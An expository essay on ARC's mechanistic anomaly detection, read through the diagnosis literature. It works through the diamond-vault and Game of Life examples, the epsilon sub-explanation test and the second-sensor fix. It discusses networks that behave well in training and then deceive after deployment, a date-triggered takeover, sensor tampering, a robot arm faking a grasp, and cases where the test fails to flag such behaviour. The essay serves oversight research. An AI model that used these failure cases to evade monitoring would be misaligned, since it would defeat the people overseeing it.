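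The condition would be too easy to meet for something a person already believes. Someone who believes that the lawn is wet and that grass is green would still believe both after being told again that grass is green, so the color of the grass would count as explaining the wet lawn. Boutilier and Becher rule this out by also requiring that if the person gave up the observation, they would give up the explanation too. The account still isn't causal, because wet grass can explain rain as well as rain can explain wet grass, since either belief can lead to the other. Every statement also predicts itself, and Boutilier and Becher rely on practical considerations to exclude such trivial explanations.

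Some explanations fail to meet even the weaker standard. In an example from Boutilier and Becher, Fred developed AIDS because he had unsafe sex. The explanation is reasonable, but someone who learned only of the unsafe sex might still believe that he hadn't developed AIDS. Peter Gärdenfors had proposed that an explanation need only raise the probability of the observation. By that standard, "flat" easily explains 0.8 volts. If one battery in ten is flat and the voltages of flat batteries are spread evenly over their range, the chance of a voltage within 0.05 of 0.8 is about 1% for a random battery and 11% for a flat one.

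### Recovering the two kinds of diagnosis

To apply their account to devices, Boutilier and Becher rank one world as more normal than another if its broken components are a proper subset of the other's. Under this ordering, a person who comes to believe that one component is broken still assumes that the rest work. They prove that the consistency-based diagnoses are then exactly the might explanations that consist of component failures, which they call "excuses", following Konolige. Requiring predictive explanations instead gives diagnoses that entail the observation, as the abductive standard demands.

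Their example is a lamp with two components, a bulb and a plug. The light can be bright, dim or dark, and it is bright if both components work. In this case the light is dim, and the hypothesis is that only the bulb is faulty.

| What the system model contains about faults | Observations the hypothesis allows | How it explains "dim" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | bright, dim or dark | only as an excuse |
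| Any fault makes the light dim or dark | dim or dark | only as an excuse |
| One fault makes it dim, two make it dark | dim | predicts it |

The model in the last row is fully predictive, so all excuses are also predictions.

The second row shows another way to deal with imprecise predictions. If "dim" and "dark" are merged into a single observation, "not bright", the bulb fault predicts it. Boutilier and Becher suggest that people can keep making finer observations if the program translates them into coarser terms before explaining them. But the translation loses information. If the battery's 0.8 volts is translated into "1.2 volts or less", "flat" predicts the observation, and so does "shorted".

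The covering set of Console and Torasso avoids this loss, and Boutilier and Becher show that their own account can express it by requiring a hypothesis to predict some observations and merely allow others. The technician can record the reading both as "1.2 volts or less", which goes in the covering set, and as "0.8 volts", which stays outside it. "Shorted" fails because it contradicts the exact reading. "Flat" passes without any assumption about the particular voltage. The technician still has to choose a suitable category, since every hypothesis would cover one as broad as "some voltage or other". "1.2 volts or less" is informative because a normal battery never gives such a reading.

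## How could one test whether a neural network's output arose for the usual reason?

ARC proposed a test called mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags an input when the network's output arises through mechanisms other than those behind its usual behavior. Anyone who has the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can compute its output on any input exactly, but can't tell from the billions of multiplications and additions whether the output arose in the usual way.

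### A diamond that appears safe

In ARC's example, a network predicts what the cameras in a vault will show over the next hour, and the owner wants to use the predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond inside. Under one plan, the network predicts that the diamond will stay in view. The diamond may still be there, or someone may tamper with the cameras or leave a fake in its place. The predicted images are the same in each case, so ARC proposes to examine how the network arrives at them.

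A simpler version of the problem occurred when OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball, as Neyman (2023) describes in *Heuristic Arguments*. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have revealed this, but Neyman argues that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to exploit gaps in any such oversight.

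ARC's idea is that the diamond's appearance on camera has a normal cause. Suppose the network simulates physics. The image normally stays the same from frame to frame because the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but only because the robber built the fake to match. ARC argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would break the normal explanation. Atoms usually stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a large disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

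Whether the explanation applies to the replica depends on how detailed it is. If it consisted only of the claim that the atoms have the same arrangement in every frame, it would apply to the replica too.

### What the test needs

The general version of the test has four ingredients:

- **The behavior, f**, assigns a number to each input. It combines the network with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe.
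- **The training set, D**, contains inputs on which people trust the behavior. For the vault, these are situations without tampering. The average of f over D is E[f].
- **The new input, x\***, is the case under test.
- **The mechanistic explanation, π**, accounts for the behavior on D in terms of the network's weights and the distribution of its inputs.

The deviation f(x\*) − E[f] is how much the behavior on the new input differs from its average on D. Suppose f is the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe. If f averages 0.80 on D and is 0.95 on the new input, the deviation is 0.15. The test is meant to determine how much of that 0.15 comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, such as the network's treatment of stronger and weaker doors, and how much comes from something new.

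The predictions also have what ARC calls a teleological explanation, which is that training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds stay where they are. This doesn't help with the test, because it explains why the network came to make such predictions, not how it makes them. A mechanistic explanation can leave out the training process, since the weights already contain everything that training contributed. Two networks that make the same predictions may need different explanations. One may represent a diamond as a basic object that persists, while another simulates atoms and light, so that the diamond's persistence is a complicated consequence of the simulation.

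ARC hopes the test would also catch a network that behaves well only for strategic reasons. For example, a network might predict videos accurately during training because accuracy keeps it in use, then give false predictions after deployment to further a goal of its own. The same parts of the network may be active in both periods, but during training its answers vary with what it represents as true, and after deployment they vary with what serves its goal.

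### Ordinary inputs, unusual mechanisms

In a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, ARC researcher Mark Xu compared mechanistic anomaly detection to quality control. A factory can measure its widgets and reject any that lie several standard deviations from the average, without knowing what a bad widget looks like. Mechanistic anomaly detection applies the same idea to the way a network processes an input. If a network learned to add in training, Xu would not want the test to flag an input just because its numbers are larger than any the network has seen, as long as the network adds them with the same algorithm.

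An input can also look ordinary and still trigger a new mechanism. ARC suggests a small test case in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Patterns called gliders move diagonally, one cell every four steps. Two sensors are 50 cells apart on a diagonal. In the training set, whenever the second sensor fires 200 steps after the first, a single glider has traveled between them. On a new input, two separate gliders hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The sensor readings match those in the training set, so only a test that examines the mechanism can detect the difference.

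Filan raised the case of a network that checks the date, behaves well before day 50 and tries to take over from then on. Its training stops at day 40. Xu replied that any explanation of its good behavior in training must include the step "the check always finds a day before 50". On day 50 this step is false, so the explanation no longer applies. The test could therefore flag the input without anyone knowing what the network was about to do. However, other facts, such as the year, are also constant in training and change later for innocent reasons, and Xu acknowledged that flagging every such change could produce too many alarms.

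Looking for outliers among the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, would take less computation. Neyman objects that a simple outlier test treats all directions of variation as equally important, although some affect the output much more than others. He adds that the anomaly may lie in a combination of activations, such as the product of three, when none of them is unusual alone. He would instead use π to find the features that explain the network's good performance on D, then predict its performance on the new input from those features alone. If they aren't enough to predict the good result, something else must have contributed to it.

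### Explaining without proving

ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove from a complex network's weights that diamonds stay put. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) describes proof as too strict a standard to be feasible. ARC's main candidate for a weaker standard is the heuristic argument, which builds an estimate step by step and uses default assumptions where information is missing. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, base such arguments on one default assumption. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the best guess for the average of their product, E[XY], is the product of their averages, E[X]E[Y].

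They illustrate this with a small circuit that takes three random bits. Near the end are two AND gates, A and B, each of which outputs 1 on 3/8 of the possible inputs. A final XOR gate outputs 1 when A and B differ. The probability of a final 1 is

P(A) + P(B) − 2 × P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, both output 1 with probability 3/8 × 3/8 = 9/64. The estimate for the final gate is then 24/64 + 24/64 − 18/64 = 30/64, or about 0.47.

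But A and B share an input, so they tend to output 1 together. Both output 1 on two of the eight possible input combinations, so P(A and B) is 16/64, not the 9/64 it would be if they were independent. The difference, 7/64, is their covariance, which measures how far they depart from independence. The formula subtracts P(A and B) twice, so the correction lowers the estimate by 14/64, from 30/64 to 16/64, or 1/4, which is the exact answer.

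The first estimate was arithmetically correct and a reasonable guess for someone who hadn't noticed the shared input, but a further argument revised it. Heuristic arguments are therefore nonmonotonic, as diagnosis is, and a revision can be drastic. For example, if we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we would predict that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. By the same reasoning, we would predict infinitely many pairs that differ by 1, and we would have to abandon that prediction after noticing that one number in each such pair is even.

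Running the circuit on many random inputs would also give an estimate near 1/4, but it wouldn't identify the shared input as the reason. Christiano and colleagues want an estimate derived from the circuit's structure, because they think this shows something about why the answer is what it is.

For a network, one version of this analysis is covariance propagation. It treats the activations in each layer as multivariate normal and calculates their means and covariances from those in the layer before. A sub-explanation could then include only some of the links between these quantities.

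ARC also mentions causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, as another possible definition of explanation. A researcher first states which parts of a network matter for a behavior and what information each part carries. The researcher then replaces activations with ones from other inputs, choosing replacements that should not affect the behavior if the statement is right. If the behavior persists, the explanation passes. ARC expected the two approaches to run into similar difficulties.

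### What ARC now counts as an explanation

According to the 2022 paper, a formal version would need a heuristic estimator with six properties. Such an estimator is a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. For instance, irrelevant arguments shouldn't change the guess, and the guess for a sum should equal the sum of the guesses for its terms. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt for circuits accepts advice about which correlations to track, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

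By 2025 ARC had a more concrete target. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) judge an explanation π by the estimates it makes possible. An estimator given π should predict a network's average output at least as accurately as one that runs the network on random inputs for the same computing time. In the first version of this requirement, π could pass by simply stating the average, which explains no more than "flat at 0.8 volts" explains a reading of 0.8 volts. They closed this loophole by requiring π to help with randomly chosen questions about the network.

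The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has not managed to define. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a June 2026 post by Michael Winer, gives the working rule that one must never assume unseen behavior resembles the behavior already seen. His example assigns +1 to whole numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 to the others, and asks for the average over the first 2³⁰ numbers, about a billion. If someone checks 100 of them and gets +1 every time, a sampling estimate would be 1. A mechanistic estimator that starts from a default average of 0 counts the 100 known values and keeps 0 for the rest, so its estimate is about 0.0000001. It needs an argument for why the values should be positive to move further from 0.

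ARC has also changed its view of what can be left unexplained. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025) objected that some facts inside a network have no deeper explanation, so it was unclear which facts needed explaining. In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher recalled that ARC had once planned to accept facts such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" as brute regularities. The worry was that "the network tells the truth" might then be accepted as one too. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone and to accept only regularities in the outside data as given. It hopes for a single π about the size of the network, built during training, and an estimator that captures finer details as it is given more compute.

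The test itself has progressed less than this work. Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of ARC's plan, "mostly on the back burner", and writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) gives less than a 50% chance that explanations are about as easy to find as the behaviors they explain. He adds in the comments that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. The procedure ARC described in 2022 therefore starts from an explanation that nobody can yet produce for a network of practical size.

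### The smallest share that the usual reasons explain

Checking whether π applies to the new input would not be enough. A network that predicts camera images well must be able to predict the results of tampering, and tampering may have a small probability on D even if no example of it occurs there. A complete π would then include tampering among its mechanisms, so it would account for both tampered and genuine images.

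The owner may not know which mechanisms in π involve tampering. But if the owner has prepared D carefully, all the bad mechanisms together should account for only a small part of the behavior on it. ARC builds the test on this limit, which it calls ε:

1. Find an explanation π of why the diamond so often appears safe on D.
2. Choose an ε larger than the share of the behavior on D that could be due to tampering or other bad reasons.
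3. List every sub-explanation, meaning a selection of the mechanisms in π, that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D. ARC calls these sub-explanations "plausibly good".
4. For the new input, work out how much of the behavior each of them explains, and take the smallest share.

If the smallest share is low, the owner treats the diamond's appearance as abnormal and rejects the plan.

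Taking the minimum means the owner never has to identify the bad mechanisms. If ε is large enough, the mechanisms that really are good account for at least 1 − ε of the behavior, so they form one of the plausibly good sub-explanations. When a new image is due entirely to tampering, that sub-explanation explains none of it, so the minimum share is zero.

Suppose a network has five separate mechanisms for predicting that the diamond will appear safe, one for each of these reasons. The probabilities are their shares of the behavior on D:

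- Nobody comes near the vault: 0.50.
- The locked door stops an intruder: 0.30.
- A guard turns an intruder away: 0.15.
- A power cut jams the door shut: 0.04.
- The cameras show an old recording: 0.01.

With ε = 0.02, a sub-explanation must account for at least 0.98 of the behavior. Only two of the 32 possible selections do so: all five reasons, and the four without the recording, which add up to 0.99. The four without the power cut add up to only 0.96. If a new image is due to a recording, the selection without the recording does not explain it at all, so the test flags the image. If the image is due to a power cut, both selections explain it fully, so it passes.

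With ε = 0.06, the threshold falls to 0.94. A selection can now omit the power cut, the recording or both, since the other three reasons add up to 0.95. The test therefore also flags a power cut, which is a false alarm because the diamond is safe behind the jammed door.

| ε | Share a selection must explain | Selections that pass | Reasons the test flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.995 | 1 | none |
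| 0.02 | 0.98 | 2 | recording |
| 0.06 | 0.94 | 4 | recording, power cut |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 8 | recording, power cut, guard |

The top row shows why ε must not be too small. The recording accounts for 0.01 of the behavior, more than the 0.005 that a selection may leave out, so every selection must include it and the test doesn't detect the tampering.

The smallest share can also lie between 0 and 1. If a prediction rests 70% on nobody coming and 30% on a power cut, the smallest share is 1 when ε = 0.02 and 0.70 when ε = 0.06. The owner then needs to set a lowest acceptable share.

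Omitting a single reason from an explanation lowers the probability it covers by exactly the probability of that reason. So when a new image has only one reason behind it, the test flags the image whenever that reason's share on D is at most ε. The procedure distinguishes a power cut from a recording only by how often each occurs. It treats rare reasons as suspect because the owner prepared D with care.

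### Rare but harmless reasons

ARC calls such false alarms mild and manageable, but its own example shows that they can become frequent. Suppose ε is one in a billion and a billion equally common mechanisms keep the diamond in view, each a different kind of object permanence. An explanation can then omit any one of them. If each image depends on just one mechanism, the test flags every image, including the ordinary ones.

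Xu estimated that false alarms should be rare on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, because a mechanism that hasn't appeared in a million training examples probably occurs in no more than about one case in a million. This is right for any single mechanism, but if there are very many rare mechanisms, their probabilities add up, and new inputs may often involve one that the training set missed.

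ARC suggests two remedies. The owner can make ε smaller, which requires a training set with even less room for tampering. The owner can also ask for plans under which the reasons the diamond stays safe occur in roughly their usual proportions, so that rare reasons remain rare. Neither helps much when the situation is new, for instance when a clever defense stops a kind of theft that never occurred in training. For that case, ARC sketched a separate fix that uses two sensors.

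### Why the mechanisms must come in fixed pieces

The minimum is informative only if each sub-explanation must include or omit a mechanism as a whole. Suppose one could include "nobody comes near the vault, except on this particular evening". Excluding that single evening barely reduces how much the selection explains on D, so the share explained easily stays above 1 − ε. But the selection explains nothing about that evening. Someone could construct such an exception for every new input, so the smallest share would always be zero and the test would flag everything. ARC therefore wants the choice to resemble picking terms from a sum, rather than training a classifier that can label any individual case good or bad.

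Ruling out one-case exceptions still leaves open how large the pieces should be. If π divides "nobody comes near the vault" by day of the week, each piece has a probability of about 0.07, so none can be left out when ε = 0.06. If π divides it by day of the year, each piece has a probability of about 0.001, and the test flags the most common and most innocent reason even when ε = 0.02.

Pieces that are too large cause the opposite error. Suppose π merges the power cut and the recording into one mechanism, "something electrical goes wrong", with a probability of 0.05. With ε = 0.02, no selection can omit it, so the test no longer detects the recording. Only the division of the explanation has changed, not the network or the training set.

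ARC acknowledges that real explanations won't divide neatly into separate terms, and even the small circuit's explanation doesn't. The correction of 14/64 comes from the input that A and B share, so it isn't obvious how much of it to count in an explanation that includes only one of the gates. ARC hoped to extend the method to such cases with a form of attribution that doesn't assume the parts' effects are additive.

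In the interview with Xu, Filan asked how general the "usual reason" can be. A network that learns a new board game, or that advises an army during an unexpected mutiny, may be reasoning as it did in training only at a very general level. A test that counts this as the usual reason might also accept a network whose strategy has always been to cooperate until it can seize power, since seizing power would follow from that same strategy. Xu called this an "extremely valid objection". A narrower definition of the usual reason would catch that network, but it might also flag the one learning the board game.

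## Which notion of explanation does that test need?

ARC's test has to decide whether π, the mechanistic explanation of a network's usual behavior, accounts for the output on a new input. The test could require only that the output be consistent with π, or it could require that the output follow from π, and the result depends on which it requires. Neither requirement is right as it stands. The closest to what the test needs is a strict form of abduction, in which every selection of mechanisms that explains the usual behavior must also explain the new output.

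### Diagnosing a network

No published work seems to compare the two kinds of diagnosis with mechanistic anomaly detection. The closest is *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), which treats explaining a classifier's answer as a diagnostic problem. Input features take the place of components, and a feature is "normal" if it keeps its actual value. The observation is hypothetical: the classifier gave a different answer from its actual one. Suppose a classifier approves loans for people with a high income and low debts, and ignores their age. For an approved applicant, the values of income and debts together force the approval, so they form a minimal conflict, which is an abductive explanation of the answer. The minimal diagnoses are income alone and debts alone, since a change in either could reverse the decision. Such explanations show which inputs mattered, but not how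 the network processed them.

Two other papers are closely related. *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) applies Reiter's definition to changes in a network's attention weights, which are part of its internal processing, but does so to find faults in the system the network monitors. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) recasts consistency-based diagnosis in terms of actual causality, the study of what caused a particular event.

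The following correspondence is therefore a proposal, which neither literature has examined.

| In diagnosis | In ARC's test |
|---|---|
| Context | The new input x* |
| Observation | The output on x*, such as "the diamond appears safe" |
| Hypothesis | A claim that certain mechanisms in π were at work |
| System model | The rules that connect those mechanisms to the output |

The fit is imperfect. A technician can't see whether a gate is broken and has to make an assumption, whereas anyone with a network's weights can compute all of its activations. For the network, the uncertainty is whether that computation counts as the usual one. A diagnostician also searches for whichever hypothesis fits, while the test checks only one, that the usual mechanisms were at work.

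### Why the full weights explain every output

The weights determine exactly one output for each input, so they form a fully predictive system model, and for such models the two notions agree. But every output passes the test if the weights themselves are the explanation, so using them doesn't avoid the choice between the notions. If the network gives a probability of 0.95 that the diamond will appear safe, the weights and the input entail 0.95, whether the plan relies on a locked door or on a fake diamond.

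A technician diagnosing a circuit compares a prediction derived from the system model with a reading from the physical device. The two can differ because the device may be broken. With the full weights, the prediction and the reading come from the same calculation, so they can't differ.

The choice of notion therefore matters only when an explanation leaves something out, as explanations of networks usually do. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation may explain only part of what a network does, and that a strict standard of equivalence makes partial explanations hard to reason about.

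The result then depends on how the test treats a missing prediction. Suppose a sub-explanation includes the locked door but omits several other mechanisms. If those mechanisms could do anything, the sub-explanation may not predict a definite output. Theseider Dupré treats a missing prediction as a prediction of the whole range of possible values, which is consistent with any output but covers no particular one.

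The test could instead set each omitted mechanism to its average effect on the training set D, as Paul Christiano suggests in a comment under ARC's post. The sub-explanation then predicts a single number, and the two notions agree again. But a prediction of 0.94 contradicts an output of 0.95, so both notions are now too strict, and almost every input would fail, including the ordinary ones.

### Two gliders that look like one

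ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through the Game of Life case in more detail. Sensors A and B are 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider takes 100 steps to travel between them. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, A would fire and B would fire 100 steps later on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. A trained program reproduces these readings by filling a grid at random and simulating the game.

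ARC's explanation of the pattern has two premises: the five live cells of a glider appear on the diagonal, and nothing gets in the glider's way. The rules of the game then imply that A fires and that B fires 100 steps later.

Suppose that on a new input, one glider passes A and breaks up on debris, and an unrelated glider happens to reach B at the right moment.

| Hypothesis | Consistent with the sensor readings? | Covers them? | Consistent with the grid? |
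|---|---|---|---|
| One glider traveled from A to B | yes | yes | no |
| A glider passed A and broke up | yes | no | yes |
| Two unrelated gliders hit A and B, 100 steps apart | yes | yes | yes |

If the sensor readings are the only observations, all three hypotheses pass under consistency-based diagnosis. Even the second passes, though it gives no reason for B to fire, because something else may have set B off. Under abductive diagnosis, the second fails, but the first still passes, although it is false. Requiring a derivation doesn't rule out a false hypothesis if we can assume the derivation's premises. Doctors often have to assume such premises, but here anyone can check them by looking at the grid.

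### Treating activations as observations

ARC proposes checking whether the two premises hold on the new input. In diagnostic terms, this adds the network's internal activations to the observations. Forty steps after passing A, a glider should be 10 cells further along. If the simulated grid has no glider there, the hypothesis "one glider traveled from A to B" contradicts an observation, and a consistency check rejects it.

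The same applies to the diamond. A network that simulates physics has to represent the robber's swap as a large disturbance of the atoms, which contradicts the premise that they stayed in a stable arrangement. The predicted image alone does not contradict that premise. Consistency becomes a useful test when activations are treated as observations, provided that someone can work out what the activations represent.

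It can still miss a broken link that π doesn't mention. Suppose π includes the premise that the atoms are stable, but not that the cameras pick up light from them. Someone leaves the diamond where it is and feeds the cameras an old recording. No premise of π is false, yet the image would look the same if the diamond were gone. A covering requirement exposes the gap, because the premise that the atoms are stable doesn't entail any image without the premise that light from them reaches the cameras.

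π should not have to cover every activation, because it would then have to reproduce the whole computation and would again explain any output. Console and Torasso's spectrum includes the combination the test needs, in which the output is in the covering set and the hypothesis only has to be consistent with the activations.

### Covered by some selection or by every selection

Abductive diagnosis succeeds as soon as one hypothesis covers the observation. This suits a doctor, because a rare disease that explains the symptoms is a good diagnosis, but it doesn't suit the owner of the vault. In the example with five reasons for the diamond to appear safe, π includes an old recording, which accounts for 0.01 of the behavior on D. When a new image comes from a recording, this mechanism is consistent with the activations and covers the image, so ordinary abduction finds an explanation in π and the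 image passes.

ARC's test changes "some" to "every". Let G be the set of plausibly good sub-explanations, those that explain at least 1 − ε of the behavior on D. If a sub-explanation π′ either covers an output or doesn't, the two standards are:

- **Ordinary abduction:** some π′ ⊆ π covers the output.
- **ARC's test:** every π′ in G covers the output.

With ε = 0.02, one member of G omits the recording and so does not cover the image. One such member is enough for the test to flag the image.

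Keenan and colleagues distinguish mechanisms consistent with a trusted set of inputs from mechanisms absent from it. Taken literally, this would make a mechanism normal if it were behind even one trusted example, whereas ARC's test can flag it as suspect because it is rare.

The difference between "some" and "every" has a counterpart in older work on default reasoning. In *Explanation and Prediction*, Poole gives the example of Dick, who is both a Quaker and a Republican. By default, Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both hawks and doves are politically motivated. Nobody can be both a hawk and a dove. Dick is therefore a dove in one extension and a hawk in the other, but he is politically motivated in both.

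Poole required a prediction to belong to every extension, because he thought membership in just one means only that something may be true, but he accepted a single explanation for an observation. ARC's test thus holds explanations to the sceptical standard that Poole used for predictions. The procedures are similar too. Poole showed that a statement belongs to every extension exactly when no scenario blocks all explanations of it, so one can check membership by looking for such a scenario. ARC's test looks for a sub-explanation that explains the behavior on D but not the new output.

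However, "every" ranges over different sets for Poole and for ARC. Poole's extensions contain as many assumptions as consistency allows, while the selections that decide ARC's test contain as few mechanisms as ε allows. ARC's test also has to exclude the one-case exceptions that would make it flag everything. For example, someone could split the glider argument by whether some distant cell is alive and drop the half that applies to the new input. ARC hopes that the remaining half would still apply, because the argument never uses that cell's state.

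### What the selections have to explain

The outcome also depends on which fact about D the selections have to explain. ARC gives illustrative rates for three ways B can fire 100 steps after A. One involves an acorn, a small pattern that grows into a much larger one. The last two columns follow from those rates.

| Reason for the pattern | Rate per step | Share of all occurrences | Share of the excess over chance |
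|---|---|---|---|
| A glider travels from A to B | 0.004% | 97.5% | 99.98% |
| A and B fire by coincidence | 0.0001% | 2.4% | none |
| An acorn between A and B sets off both | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Suppose a selection must explain at least 99.9% of the pattern's occurrences. It can't omit coincidence, which accounts for 2.4% of them, so two unrelated gliders pass the test. If it must instead explain at least 99.9% of the correlation between the sensors, meaning the excess over chance, it can omit coincidence, which contributes nothing, and the test flags the two gliders. The acorn is rare enough to omit in both cases, so the test flags it either way.

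### A share instead of an entailment

Covering is all-or-nothing, but heuristic arguments produce estimates. Their advantage, according to *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), is that a complex property of a network may have a short heuristic argument even if it has no short proof.

In the earlier example, the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe averages 0.80 on D and is 0.95 on the new input. If the usual mechanisms alone would lead us to expect 0.92, they account for 0.12 of the 0.15 difference, or 80%. Under entailment, this partial explanation fails just as it would if the mechanisms accounted for none of the difference. ARC's test uses the share itself, here 80%, and takes the smallest such share over all the selections in G.

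Boutilier and Becher also weaken the requirement that an explanation entail the observation. They discuss the philosopher Carl Hempel's example of Jim, who catches measles after close contact with his infected brother. The contact explains the illness without entailing it, and Hempel required only that an explanation make the observation highly probable.

Something can make an output very likely without contributing much to it. A locked door makes it very likely that the diamond will appear safe, but if the cameras are showing an old recording, the door contributes nothing to the image. An account of explanation based on what one would expect could accept the door as the explanation, while the test has to determine what actually produced this output.

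### Could π explain an unsafe output too?

In the comments under ARC's post, Ramana Kumar objected that π might explain the network's outputs even on inputs where the diamond is not safe. π is about circuits inside the network, whereas a person would give the explanation he called φ, that there is a diamond in the vault, the cameras work, and the network predicts accurately. Both explanations hold on D. But the circuits that seem to track a lasting object may do so only on inputs like those in D. On a new input, they might predict an undisturbed diamond after a theft, and π would still explain the output even though φ was false.

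Christiano replied that the test doesn't depend on one explanation. Some sub-explanations may account for both the behavior on D and the unsafe output on the new input, as long as another accounts only for the behavior on D. He also doubted that Kumar's scenario was possible, and asked what would happen in the vault to make the diamond look undisturbed. If the robber left a fake, for example, one would have to describe a circuit that handles real diamonds and the substitution in the same way. Christiano said he could not find such a case and invited others to construct one.

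Vikrant Varma suggested a network that reasons about deception throughout training, so that this reasoning is part of π. Christiano answered that on D the reasoning always ends in the decision to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace the reasoning with that fixed decision and still explain the behavior on D. When the network decides to lie, this sub-explanation no longer accounts for its output, so the test flags the output.

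The reply works if a selection can separate the pieces of π that handle safe cases from those that handle unsafe ones. If one piece handles both, as when π merges the power cut and the recording, "every" gives no more protection than "some".

Christiano expects separable pieces partly because of an example from mathematics. If n is prime, xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n, for every integer x. The same is true of the Carmichael numbers, a rare class of composite numbers, of which 561 is the smallest. So a number can pass this check for two quite different reasons, but a fast algorithm can tell which reason applies. Christiano knew of no case with two clearly distinct mechanisms that an efficient algorithm couldn't distinguish.

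Such an algorithm may be hard to find, however. He gives the example of a deliberately scrambled circuit that outputs 1 if A or B is true. Anyone who knows how to unscramble the circuit can easily check which of the two was true, but working out how is hard. A test that has to find its own sub-explanations would face the same difficulty.

Kumar also argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a network that "knows" the diamond is unsafe while the usual explanation still applies, and he thought ARC had in effect defined such knowledge as the failure of the usual explanation. Christiano replied that a counterexample need not depend on what "know" means. A trained network would refute the approach if it carried out a coherent plan to tamper with the sensors and no heuristic argument distinguished this from the normal reason.

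### When the safe reason is new

Requiring every selection to explain the output can also be too strict. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond on D, but the network has still learned what would happen if someone did. ARC considers three ways for the diamond to appear safe:

- Nobody tries to steal it.
- Someone tries, and a clever defense stops them.
- Someone tampers with the sensors.

The first accounts for nearly all of the behavior on D, so a selection can omit either of the others. If the owner considers a plan with a clever new defense, the test flags it just as it would flag tampering. ARC regards this as much more serious than the occasional false alarm on familiar inputs.

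The commenter Vaniver thought it was a central obstacle, because people often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. A new cancer drug can't cure a patient "for the normal reason" if nothing has cured that cancer before. Christiano replied under ARC's post that one wants the patient to appear on camera for the normal reason, but doesn't want them to remain healthy for the normal reason. The usual explanation should still cover how the patient's health leads to the image, but the cause of that health may be new.

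ARC sees some value in the test even without a fix. A plan could be too complex for any human to understand without changing the last step, from diamond to camera. And if the aim is to catch a deceptive network, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine.

### A second sensor

A single camera can't separate the diamond's safety from everything else that leads to the image. ARC's proposed repair adds a pressure plate under the diamond. The behavior to explain is now that the camera and the plate both look undisturbed. A sub-explanation must meet two requirements:

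1. On D, it explains at least 1 − ε of this joint behavior.
2. On the new input, it explains the camera reading and the plate reading, each taken separately.

The test searches for the qualifying sub-explanation that explains the least of the joint behavior on the new input. The table lists the links in π that matter and shows whether each requirement forces a sub-explanation to include them.

| Link | Needed on D? | Needed for the readings after a clever defense? | Needed for the readings after tampering? |
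|---|---|---|---|
| Clever defense → diamond safe | no | yes | no |
| Diamond safe → each sensor looks undisturbed | yes | yes | no |
| Diamond safe → the sensors agree | yes | no | no |
| Tampering → each sensor looks undisturbed | no | no | yes |
| Tampering → the sensors agree | no | no | no |

After a clever defense, a sub-explanation can no longer omit the defense, because without it the camera reading would be unexplained. The sub-explanation must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because it needs that link on D. Together these links explain the joint behavior, so the plan passes.

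After tampering, a sub-explanation has to include the links from tampering to each sensor. But it can omit the link from tampering to the sensors' agreement, because neither requirement depends on that link. The sub-explanation then explains each reading but not why both look undisturbed together, so the test flags the plan.

The repair, like OBS+, specifies what must be covered. In the original test, a plausibly good selection doesn't have to cover anything on the new input. The repair requires it to cover the two separate readings, but not their agreement. As with diagnoses, requiring more to be covered can only remove candidates. The smallest share among the remaining candidates can't be lower than before, so for the same joint behavior and ε, the second requirement never adds a false alarm. But it may keep the test from flagging an output that it would otherwise have flagged.

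It also relies on the same assumption of completeness. Putting the camera reading in the covering set assumes that π contains the reading's actual cause. If the defense relies on something absent from π, no sub-explanation covers the readings, so there is no smallest share. The owner would presumably have to treat this as an alarm, so a sufficiently novel defense would still fail the test.

The parallel with OBS+ fails in one respect, because in ordinary logic a hypothesis that entails each reading also entails both together, so no selection could cover the readings without covering their agreement. The repair needs the weaker kind of explanation that heuristic arguments provide. Suppose that in half of all thefts the robber successfully tampers with both sensors, and in the other half with neither. Each sensor then looks undisturbed with probability 1/2. A selection that leaves out the link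 between the sensors gets this probability right for each one, but the default assumption of independence then gives a probability of 1/4 that both look undisturbed, when the true probability is 1/2.

These probabilities describe many thefts, but the test applies to a single input. ARC says it isn't clear what a correlation means for a single example. It thinks the idea makes sense for cumulant propagation, which generalizes covariance propagation, but doesn't know how far this extends.

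ARC hopes that the same method would recognize gliders with an unusual origin, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that emits one glider after another. ARC's explanation assumes that gliders form by chance in the initial grid, so the original test would flag any that came from a gun. With two sensors, the test might instead identify the latest common cause of both firings, which is the passing glider, however that glider arose.

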